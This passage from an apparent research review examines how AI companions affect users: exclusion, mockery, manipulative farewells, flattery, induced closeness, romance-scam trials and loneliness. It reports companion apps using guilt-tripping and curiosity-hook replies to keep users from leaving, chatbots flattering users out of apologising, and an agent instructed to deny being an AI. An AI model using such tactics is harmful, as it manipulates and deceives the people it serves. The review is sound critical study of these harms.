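Four minutes without a cartoon ball has a surprisingly large effect. Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues (2015), in *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. They expressed the effect as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary:

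d = (average of included players − average of excluded players) / standard deviation

The average effect was above 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical excluded player felt worse than about 92% of included players. The effect held across countries, ages and lengths of game. But the standard game leads players to think that other people have left them out, so this figure can't be applied directly to exclusion by machines.

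### Players who know they face a computer

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, tried to find a form of exclusion so trivial that it would no longer hurt. In their first experiment, they convinced some players that a computer controlled the other figures and let the rest believe they were playing with people. Exclusion lowered satisfaction of all four needs to a comparable degree in both groups.

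A player might still have suspected that someone meant to hurt her, so in a second experiment the researchers also varied whether players thought the others, human or computer, had been following a script. Exclusion was similarly unpleasant even when players thought it was scripted. Zadro and colleagues concluded that people have a primitive, automatic sensitivity to the slightest hint of exclusion.

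Williams suggests that people evolved to react to signs of exclusion before considering whether the threat is real. For our ancestors, failing to notice that the group was turning against them could mean death, while a false alarm caused only some distress. If people do react before they reflect, knowing that the other player is a program may come too late to prevent the reaction. The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the experimental result doesn't depend on it.

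Boredom might explain part of the result. A person who has to watch two figures play without her has nothing to do, and that alone could lower her sense of control. Boredom is a less likely explanation for her feeling that she didn't belong. Results described as "comparable" may also still differ, since an experiment can easily miss a moderate difference between two groups when both show a large effect.

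The more recent *Who Ignores You Matters* put 117 people in a manufacturing scenario where a human, a human-like robot or an industrial robot either included or ignored them. Exclusion threatened their needs most when it came from the human and least when it came from the industrial robot. Participants tended to attribute the human's behaviour to dislike and the robot's to programming. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had likewise found that people did not grant a computer interviewer the same social status as a human one. Contrary to what the 2004 experiments suggested, knowing that the other party is a machine seems to reduce the hurt, though it doesn't reliably remove it.

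The reaction may also depend on age. In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk had 244 people watch a human player either exclude an AI player or treat it fairly. Participants generally responded to the AI player as a social being, but younger ones did so less. Because they only watched, the study doesn't establish that young people mind less when a machine excludes them. The finding is still a reason not to assume that users now react as players did in 2004.

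*Expecting Exclusion*, by Jauch, Büttner and colleagues, tested whether people cope better with a rejection they expect, and found no meaningful benefit across four studies with 1,159 participants. The question is relevant to companion chats because many users have heard that chatbots sometimes produce strange or unkind replies, which could prepare them. In the first study, all players knew that they would play with computer-generated figures, and the researchers warned some of them that exclusion was likely. The warning softened the effect of exclusion in that study but not in the three that followed.

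Players' approval of the rules did make a difference in an earlier experiment that Jauch and colleagues discuss. Those who endorsed a competitive way of playing minded exclusion much less. By analogy, a user who asks for a sarcastic companion because she enjoys the sparring may shrug off a remark that would upset someone whose companion had always been kind.

### Robots that keep the ball to themselves

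Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Excluded by Robots*, moved the game from a screen to a physical table. A participant sat at a round table with two robots, one resembling a desk lamp and the other a ball rolling on a dome. Neither had a face or a voice. A magnet under the table moved a real ball between the three players, and the robots turned to follow it. Over 39 throws in about five minutes, the robots passed the ball to the participant 4, 13 or 29 times, depending on the group.

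People who got the ball only 4 times reported a worse mood and a weaker sense of control, belonging and meaningful existence than those who got a fair share. Their self-esteem was not significantly lower, but being the favourite did raise self-esteem.

Participants answering questionnaires may guess what the researchers hope to hear, so Erel and colleagues also timed how quickly people recognised words on a screen. People normally take slightly longer to recognise negative words than neutral ones, but the delay disappears when the words fit what they have just experienced. After exclusion, the delay disappeared for words such as "invisible", but it remained in the other two groups. Politeness towards the researchers would not easily explain this result.

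The interviews are perhaps more revealing. Eleven of the twelve excluded participants described feeling left out, and one wondered whether she had done something wrong. Another tried to convince herself that the robots were only robots but noticed that she "was feeling things" anyway. Another said, "It's just something, a machine, but it makes you feel things." These participants knew they were dealing with machines. With only twelve people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the interviews suggest that this knowledge isn't enough to prevent people from feeling excluded.

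### From silence to words

None of this involved language, and exclusion is an odd model for a chatbot, which answers every message. Williams distinguished ostracism, ignoring and excluding someone, from rejection, explicitly telling someone they are not wanted. A companion that writes "I don't want to talk to you any more" is rejecting the user. Williams found almost no research showing that the two have different consequences and used the terms interchangeably, but their consequences may still differ.

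People can be excluded through text alone. *Ostracism via virtual chat room* describes an experiment in which 54 people chatted online with two partners who were working with the researchers. Included participants received a third of the messages, and excluded ones received 15%. The excluded group reported lower satisfaction of their basic needs, more anger and stronger feelings of being hurt. Receiving few replies on a screen is therefore enough to cause distress, even without faces or voices. But the partners were people, so the experiment didn't measure how much of that distress would remain if participants knew they were writing to a program.

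Erel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people played Connect 4 against a robot. When the robot told players that it didn't want to play with them again, their self-esteem fell compared with that of players it had not rejected. The silent robots with the ball had no such effect. Words may explain the difference, since they can refer to a person directly. The two experiments can't establish this because they used different robots and different games, but it would be easy to test.

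In a 2019 Carnegie Mellon University study, 40 people each played 35 rounds of a strategy game against a human-like robot that either encouraged or disparaged them. Both groups improved with practice, but the disparaged players did worse than the encouraged ones. Because the study measured how well people played, the result doesn't depend on their willingness to admit that the robot had affected them.

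The comparison leaves some doubt about the cause, because encouragement may have helped one group as much as disparagement held the other back. Separating the two effects would require a group that played against a neutral robot. A lower score also doesn't prove hurt feelings, since any stream of comments can distract a player. Even so, people who knew they were playing a robot made different decisions depending on what it said to them.

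A robot also has a body and a voice, which a text companion usually lacks. PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* describes an experiment comparing a human-like robot called NAO with one shaped like a lamp. NAO expressed strong disagreement aloud and in personal terms, which created a negative atmosphere and harmed the connection between the people involved. The lamp's disapproving gestures did not have this effect. The researchers attribute the difference to the intensity of the feedback. But NAO both looked more human and used speech, so the experiment can't show the effect of its words alone.

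### A chatbot that makes fun of its user

For *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) built a text-only chatbot, with no physical body, on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It recommended films to volunteers in German, with different instructions for different groups. One version used aggressive humour, which the paper defines as sarcasm, teasing or other jokes made without enough regard for how they might affect the user. Other versions made friendly jokes, made fun of themselves or stayed serious, and a control group used the model without any personality instructions.

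The analysis covered 172 people, 39 of whom had the aggressive version. These 39 rated its humour as far more aggressive than the control group did, with an average of 4.00 against 1.88. They were also less satisfied, with an average of 2.77 against 3.68. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the difference in satisfaction is about 1.1 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider large.

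Enjoyment of the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups, so a chatbot can be unsatisfying without being unpleasant to talk to. People also felt less social presence, the sense of being with someone, when the chatbot's jokes were aggressive than when they were friendly.

Dregger and colleagues did not ask whether anyone felt hurt. A dissatisfied user may be hurt, or may only want a film recommendation without the teasing. The analysis also left out 45 people because it required at least five exchanges and twelve minutes, a sensible quality check in most online studies. If the people who disliked the teasing most gave up early, this requirement might have excluded some of them, and the published figures would then understate the reaction.

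Most laboratory work on chatbots' criticism is gentler still. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared direct feedback with two softer styles in 158 people. Each had two short conversations with a chatbot, which gave the feedback in its last message, and the whole study took each person about eight minutes. Such experiments can help designers decide how bluntly a chatbot should correct someone, but they are weak evidence of how users are affected when a companion they have confided in for months mocks their bodies.

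An experiment closer to that case would need to have a language model insult people about something they care about, compare them with a matching group who thought a person had written the same words, and measure hurt directly. It would also need to include people who already had a bond with the chatbot, since every participant in the experiments described here was using the machine for the first time. Researchers could recruit existing companion users, but an ethics committee would have good reason to object to a study that deliberately made their companions insult them.

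### Lasting effects and verbal abuse between people

Most of these studies measured feelings within minutes, but the effects of a rigged ball game can last for hours. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (2024) followed up Cyberball players after they had left the laboratory. Several hours later, the excluded players still reported a more negative impact from the experiment than the included players did. By then the researchers had explained to everyone that the rejection was not real, and an extended version of that explanation had failed to restore the excluded players' mood. Annoyance at being deceived is unlikely to explain the difference, because the included players had been deceived too.

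People do not seem to get used to exclusion either. Jauch and colleagues cite research in which its effects did not weaken with repetition. Someone who talks to a companion every day therefore can't count on the tenth cold reply hurting less than the first.

Effects that last for hours are still far short of lasting harm. Hartgerink and colleagues describe Williams's theory that people respond to ostracism in three stages. They feel immediate pain, then they reflect and try to recover, and after months or years of exclusion they may give up and feel helpless, depressed and worthless. Researchers can ethically use laboratory experiments to study only the early stages, so they study the last stage in people who have been ignored or abused outside the laboratory.

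There is considerable evidence that words between people can do lasting damage. In 2025 Mark Bellis and colleagues published an analysis of surveys that asked more than 20,000 adults in England and Wales about their childhoods and current mental well-being. Adults who recalled verbal abuse were more likely to have low well-being, and the association was about as strong as the one for physical abuse. Such surveys rely on memory, and unhappy adults may remember more cruelty. Families in which parents belittle their children also tend to have other problems, and statistical adjustment is unlikely to account for them fully. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that only physical abuse does lasting harm.

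Findings from surveys of childhood verbal abuse can't simply be carried over to chatbots. A child depends on her parents for food, shelter and her first idea of what she is worth, and she can't leave. The abuse may go on for years, and the contempt behind it is usually real. An adult who has used an app for a month is in a very different position, even if the app sends her the same words. A lonely fourteen-year-old who talks to a companion for hours every night is somewhat closer to the child's position, though she doesn't depend on it for food or shelter. Neither the childhood surveys nor five minutes of Cyberball can measure how much closer she is.

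## Experiments on manipulation, flattery and induced closeness

Manipulation is easier to study in a laboratory than cruelty, because most manipulative messages are mild enough for an ethics committee to allow. Researchers can send volunteers the kinds of replies that companion apps already produce. Some of these experiments measure how volunteers feel and also what they do, such as how long they stay in a chat or whether they agree to a request.

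### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The most detailed study of manipulation by companions is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues. It concerns the moment when a user says goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), between 11% and 20% of users explicitly said goodbye, depending on the data set. On some apps, more than half did after longer conversations. De Freitas points out that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which is when a company that earns money from engagement is most tempted to delay them.

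The researchers began with an audit, in which they sent prepared messages to deployed products and classified the replies. They tested five popular companion apps and Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness. Each time, they opened a new account or a fresh conversation, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times with each app. Two people sorted the replies independently and almost always agreed. They found six tactics, and some replies used more than one:

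- Premature exit (34% of the manipulative replies) suggests that the user is leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?"
- Emotional neglect (21%) implies that her leaving hurts the companion, as in "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"
- Pressure to respond (20%) asks questions that she would have to stay to answer, as in "Why? Are you going somewhere?"
- Fear of missing out (16%) offers a reward for staying, such as a selfie that the companion has supposedly just taken.
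- Restraint (13%) implies that she needs the companion's permission to go. In one reply the character grabs her by the arm and adds, "No, you're not going."
- Ignoring the goodbye (3%) means continuing as if she hadn't written it. An invented example is a companion that answers "I'm off to bed" by asking which film to watch next.

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the figure to 31.2% (374 of 1,200). An early abstract of the paper gave 43%, which some accounts of the study may still quote. The abstract also refers to "1,200 real farewells", but the researchers supplied the goodbyes and only the replies came from the apps.

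Because the tactics appeared after four exchanges with a new user, they seem to be part of how these apps normally behave, but it is less clear who is responsible for them. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, some of which may have been written to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. Flourish shows that a companion can work without them. It used none in 200 attempts, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5%.

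A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. De Freitas and colleagues call the manipulative goodbye a relational dark pattern. The app leaves the exit visible but relies on the manners people learn from dealing with one another.

### One more thing

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Everyone then had to choose and send a short goodbye. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of six groups, which determined Jessie's reply. The control group received a friendly goodbye wishing them a peaceful day, and each of the other five groups received one of the tactics from the audit (the researchers left out ignoring the goodbye). A prominent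 "End Conversation" button then appeared, and people could leave or carry on for up to ten more minutes.

People in the control group, who received a friendly goodbye, sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Another group received a curiosity hook, a version of the fear-of-missing-out tactic in which Jessie wrote that it wanted to say "one more thing" before they left. They sent an average of 3.60 further messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did.

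News reports often repeat the paper's claim that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure refers to the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook, and it is so large because the control group sent almost none. People who saw the hook sent about three more messages, of roughly five words each, and stayed 82 seconds longer. If the hook worked equally well every day, which nobody has tested, it would add about eight hours of chatting per user per year.

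The researchers then repeated the comparison between the hook and a neutral goodbye with 1,160 people, chosen to resemble the US population. Some talked to Jessie for 5 minutes beforehand and others for 15. The hook worked about equally well in both groups, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an existing relationship.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants in the first experiment rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how interested they had been in continuing for pleasure. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a message changes a feeling and whether that feeling predicts behavior. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect on how long people stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. Anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words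 under all five tactics, but not for the extra time. Annoyed people apparently wrote a quick retort, such as "Are you threatening me?", and left.

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, which weakens the defence that people stay on these apps simply because they are having a good time. In the repeat experiment, people who received the hook after five minutes averaged 68 out of 100 for curiosity, compared with 50 in the control group, but the two groups expected almost the same enjoyment (58 and 56).

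Guilt did not explain it either, although Jessie's plea that it existed solely for the user seems designed to cause guilt. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter much, because people tend to feel guilty towards those they are close to, and the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. We can therefore infer little from this result about someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

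The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work. The researchers could randomize only the messages, and they asked about feelings after the conversation ended. Someone who had stayed for several minutes might have inferred from this that she must have been curious.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. Among those answering Jessie's plea, 54% were polite and 21% were hostile, including one who wrote "you're going to stop existing lol". One participant answered repeated pleas by assuring Jessie that it had been "more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had "grabbed", offered to come back after eight that evening. People in the Stanford experiments were similarly polite to computers, giving a computer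 kinder ratings when that same computer asked for them.

### Which tactics people resent

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and rated it on 100-point scales. The table shows their average ratings alongside the number of messages that people in the live chat sent after each kind of reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards in the live chat | Would stop using the app | Would speak badly of it | Company deserves to be sued |
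|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 74 | 67 | 37 |

The hook kept people longest and did the company no measurable damage on any of these ratings. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but they didn't seem to hold that against the app. So fear of losing customers might persuade a company to drop the pleas and the arm-grabbing but keep the hook. In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas suggests that companies reconsider these tactics or perhaps use "only" some of them. That may be sound business advice, but it would leave users exposed to the most effective tactic.

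The abstract of De Freitas's April 2026 talk on the work includes the further finding that people who perceive manipulative intent behind the message are less likely to stay out of curiosity. The abstract's term for this is a "cognitive defense".

None of the participants had talked to Jessie before, and all of them said goodbye because they were instructed to. Real users might be harder to delay if they have somewhere to be, or easier if they love their companion. The researchers did not measure whether anyone slept worse, felt worse or neglected a friend as a result. A 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, separates risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from commercial incentives and research on dark patterns, and treats the inferred risks as hypotheses. Manipulative goodbyes fall somewhere between the two, because experiments have shown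 that they change what people do, but nobody has shown that they leave people worse off.

### Flattery and the apology that never comes

Unlike a plea or a hook, which interrupts a user who is already trying to leave, a flattering reply gives the user no reason to leave. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

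Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the Reddit posters and read a reply that either supported them or explained why they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

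After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves more in the right than the others did, by about one point (25%) on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where feeling in the right rose by 62% and 43%, and willingness to repair fell by 28% and 21%.

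People also trusted the chatbot more when it flattered them. A preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the live chat, participants rated the flattering version 9% higher for moral qualities such as integrity and 8% higher for competence. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Participants described the chatbot as objective or fair about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't. The flattering replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may partly explain why users became less willing to apologise.

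The main difficulty is that the live-chat experiment compared flattery with condemnation. The researchers told the other version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from a harsh chatbot pushing people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose ambiguous kinds of conflict, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. They measured only intentions and did not check whether participants went on to apologise.

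Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the ordinary chatbot that this comparison lacked. They instructed three versions of a more recent OpenAI model to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and left a fourth with its default behaviour. In one study, 200 people each discussed political questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people received feedback on emails they had drafted.

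People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate either flattering version significantly above the default, and the versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. With about fifty people per version, each study could easily have missed a modest effect. A political question is also less personal than a quarrel with a sister. The default was already fairly flattering. On one standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly flattering one. These results suggest that a company loses approval by making its chatbot more candid but may gain little by making it more flattering.

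### Making friends in a quarter of an hour

The concern about seduction is that a program can create intimacy without contributing anything of its own. The Fast Friends Procedure is a standard way for psychologists to make strangers feel close. Two people take turns answering questions and reading each other's answers, and they grow closer by revealing personal things. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran a text version online with 492 students at German universities.

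The researchers prepared all the partners' answers in advance, though participants believed the exchange was live. Some answers came from real students who had answered the questions in a laboratory. The others came from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers had prompted to invent six students and answer as them. Afterwards, participants indicated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees.

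In the first study, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was human. Some participants answered small-talk questions, and others answered deeper ones, such as one about their most treasured memory. After the deeper questions, people felt closer to the invented students played by the AI than to the real students, with average closeness ratings of 4.48 and 3.85. After small talk, there was no reliable difference.

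The likely reason is that the AI's answers were more revealing. Words about the self, emotions and other people made up about 38% of them, compared with 32% of the real students' answers, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. A real student who writes about a painful memory risks having a stranger mock or repeat it, while the invented students had no such memories and nothing to lose. Participants also revealed slightly more about themselves when the AI had written the answers, which is useful to anyone who wants to exploit them.

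The second study tested what happens when people believe they are dealing with an AI. Among 334 people who answered the deeper questions, those whose partner was labelled an AI felt less close afterwards than those whose partner was labelled a human, with averages of 3.72 and 4.17. They also wrote shorter answers. But closeness still rose over the exchange in both groups, by about 1.0 point when people thought their partner was an AI and about 1.2 points when they thought it was a person.

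The results may underestimate what current companions can do. Unlike companions, the partners in this experiment never responded to anything the participant wrote, and the model was already out of date when the paper appeared. But answering personal questions might make people feel warmer towards any partner, and no group answered them without a partner. The researchers also paired heterosexual students with partners of the same gender to exclude romance. A friendly feeling after 15 minutes is very different from an attachment formed over weeks.

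### Romance scams

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer feigns friendship or romance by text for weeks or months and then steers the victim towards a fraudulent cryptocurrency investment. Criminal groups run these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in the business and five victims. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only contacted victims and won their trust.

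All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. None described a scam that ran without people. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a language model to do the whole job, and senior staff kept the final stage, in which they take the victim's money, for themselves.

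To test whether an AI could build the necessary trust, the researchers asked volunteers to text each of two new acquaintances on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers thought both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent waited before replying, made small typing errors and got in touch again after long silences. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic.

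The 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI partner more than the human one. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive". Another had asked whether their new friend was using AI to write his answers and believed him when he denied it. After learning that the friend was an AI, this participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

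The sample was so small that 46% and 18% amount to about ten people and four people. The human partner also recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were employees texting as part of their jobs, without the months of practice that a working scammer has. The experiment shows that a language model can win enough trust in a week for some people to do as it asks, but not that it is better at this than a professional.

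Neither experiment tested seduction. A study in which a chatbot falsely declared its love to lonely volunteers would raise much the same ethical objections as one in which it insulted them, although some deployed apps make sexual advances to their users without any ethics review.

### Whether knowing and being able to leave protects people

Knowing that they are talking to an AI seems to protect people from some kinds of influence more than others. This matters because people who defend companion apps often say that users know they are talking to a program and can leave. In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had. The wording was identical, and the stated source did not significantly change how much flattery affected people's judgement. The people who stayed for Jessie's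 "one more thing" also knew that Jessie was an AI. An AI label made people respond less only in the work on closeness, and even there most of the effect remained.

A possible explanation is that closeness depends partly on believing that there is someone to be close to. An argument that you were right to be angry is just as persuasive whoever wrote it, and people can be curious about a hint without believing that anyone gave it. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has compared all of these effects in the same people. The defence also assumes that someone has told the user they are talking to an AI. The volunteer who asked whether their friend was using AI was right to suspect it but got a false answer, because the researchers had instructed the agent to deny being an AI.

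Strangers talking to Jessie were fairly free to leave. They could end the chat with two clicks, and even the hook delayed them by only a minute or two on average. But the argument that users are free to leave usually goes further, claiming that those who stay have chosen to and so have no grounds for complaint. That is hard to accept, because the hook kept people in the chat without making them expect to enjoy it more, and most of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving.

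Being able to leave the chat offers even less protection against flattery. Someone whose companion has just told her she was right in an argument with her sister has no reason to close the app. If the flattery keeps her from apologizing, her sister can't protect herself by leaving, because she was never in the conversation.

If the newer finding about curiosity holds up, people may be best protected by knowing what a message is for. A user who realises that "before you go" is meant to keep her in the app may find it easier to ignore than one who knows only that a program wrote it. That suggests warning users about the tactic itself, although a warning softened the effect in only one of four experiments in the exclusion studies by Jauch and colleagues.

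## Controlled trials lasting weeks: comfort, attachment and dependence

Most people who keep talking to an AI companion do so because it makes them feel better. Anyone judging the harms has to weigh them against that comfort. The comfort may also contribute to some harms, since people become attached to whatever reliably soothes them. Attachment takes longer than fifteen minutes to form, so researchers have run trials in which volunteers use a chatbot daily for one to six weeks.

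### Relief from loneliness

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) started with a single 15-minute session. They randomly assigned people to talk to a friendly chatbot called Jessie, talk to another person online, watch YouTube, or do nothing. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after, on statements such as "I feel left out".

On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 after a chat with Jessie and from 38.4 to 31.3 after a chat with a person. Both drops are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call small. Loneliness rose by about five points among people who did nothing, and the slight fall after watching YouTube could have been chance. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to Jessie and 46 to another person. The human partner was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result doesn't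 show that a chatbot is as good as a friend.

The next trial lasted a week. Of the people who completed it, 314 talked to a newer version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day, and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Jessie's users were on average 5.9 points less lonely after each day's chat than before it, but the relief did not build up. Loneliness drifted down over the week in both groups, so that decline can't be attributed to Jessie. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a later review, describes the relief as acute rather than durable.

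To find out what reduced loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same language model. These were the caring Jessie, a formal assistant that would help with any task without responding emotionally, and a chatbot that would discuss only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after Jessie and 2.1 after the formal assistant, but did not fall after the third chatbot. Participants also rated how heard they had felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The average ratings out of 100 were 71 for Jessie, 25 for the formal assistant and 12 for the third chatbot.

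A mediation analysis attributed more of the relief to feeling heard than to the chatbot's competence. As with curiosity in the farewell experiments, the researchers randomised which chatbot people used but not how they felt. People who left the chat in a good mood may have both rated the chatbot higher and reported less loneliness. The difference in loneliness between the chatbots is better supported. When the researchers asked a further 713 people about loneliness only after the chat, to avoid prompting them with earlier questions, Jessie's users still averaged 25.6, against 36.9 for users of the very limited chatbot.

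These results favor companion apps, but they also weaken one defense of them, that words from a machine can't affect people. The three chatbots differed in little except what they wrote. If text that seems caring can make a person feel less alone even when she knows a program produced it, there is no obvious reason why text that seems contemptuous would not affect her too.

### A month with ChatGPT

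Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial jointly, and four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three chat formats with three types of topic. The format was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Participants either talked about whatever they liked or received a daily prompt, which was personal (such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

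At the end of the month, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and saw less of other people. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and on problematic use, which means compulsive use with bad consequences for the rest of life. The researchers had adjusted for people's scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, rather than being randomly assigned a duration, so these results don't establish that long conversations make people dependent. Participants' averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28.

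The link could therefore run the other way, with people talking longer because they are lonely or already need the chatbot. Something else could also cause both. Suppose a participant's partner leaves her in the second week. She becomes lonelier, sees fewer people and spends her evenings typing, so by the end of the month it looks as if the chatbot has isolated her. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't solve this, because she wasn't lonely then. Researchers could settle this with a trial in which they tell half of the volunteers to stop after five minutes and the other half to continue for an hour.

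The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Across all nine conditions, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can compare kinds of chatbot use, but it can't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those who typed ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use than those who spoke. The gaps were small, at 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.07 to 0.11 on a five-point dependence scale. Still, they go against the common assumption that a human-sounding voice makes a chatbot more absorbing. The text version's messages were more emotional, with 47% showing empathy, compared with 43% for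 the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves when typing. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private and lets users imagine whatever voice suits them.

Comparing people at equal use can mislead, though, because text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keen for a text user, while someone who talked for six minutes was typical of the engaging-voice group. If the keenest users are also the most dependent, text would look worse at equal use even if both formats had the same effect. Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not people picked from each group because they spent equal time.

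The advantage of voice also shrank as daily use rose. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. Fang and colleagues note that the neutral voice more often failed to offer support, so a chatbot that seems cold may not be a safe alternative to one that seems warm.

The results by topic were also mixed. People given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and advice without any sense of friendship, which would also be a problem, but a different one from falling in love with a persona.

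In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) stress that all these effects are small and suggest that they may reflect only small changes in behaviour. Most participants were hardly dependent. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45, where 1 was the lowest possible. A few people could still have been in real difficulty, but an average that low rules out dependence as the usual result of a few minutes of use a day.

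### How a steering vector sets the dose

A trial of companion-like behaviour should vary only that behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of them worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They wanted to vary how relationship-seeking a model was, meaning how far it simulated emotion, disclosed things about itself and signalled that it was invested in the user.

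Developers usually change a chatbot's manner through written instructions, but a user can undo these by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal calculations.

1. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next.
2. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. In an invented example, a user writes that she has had an awful day. One reply is "I hate that you went through that, I've been thinking about you", and the other is "Which problem would you like to address first?"
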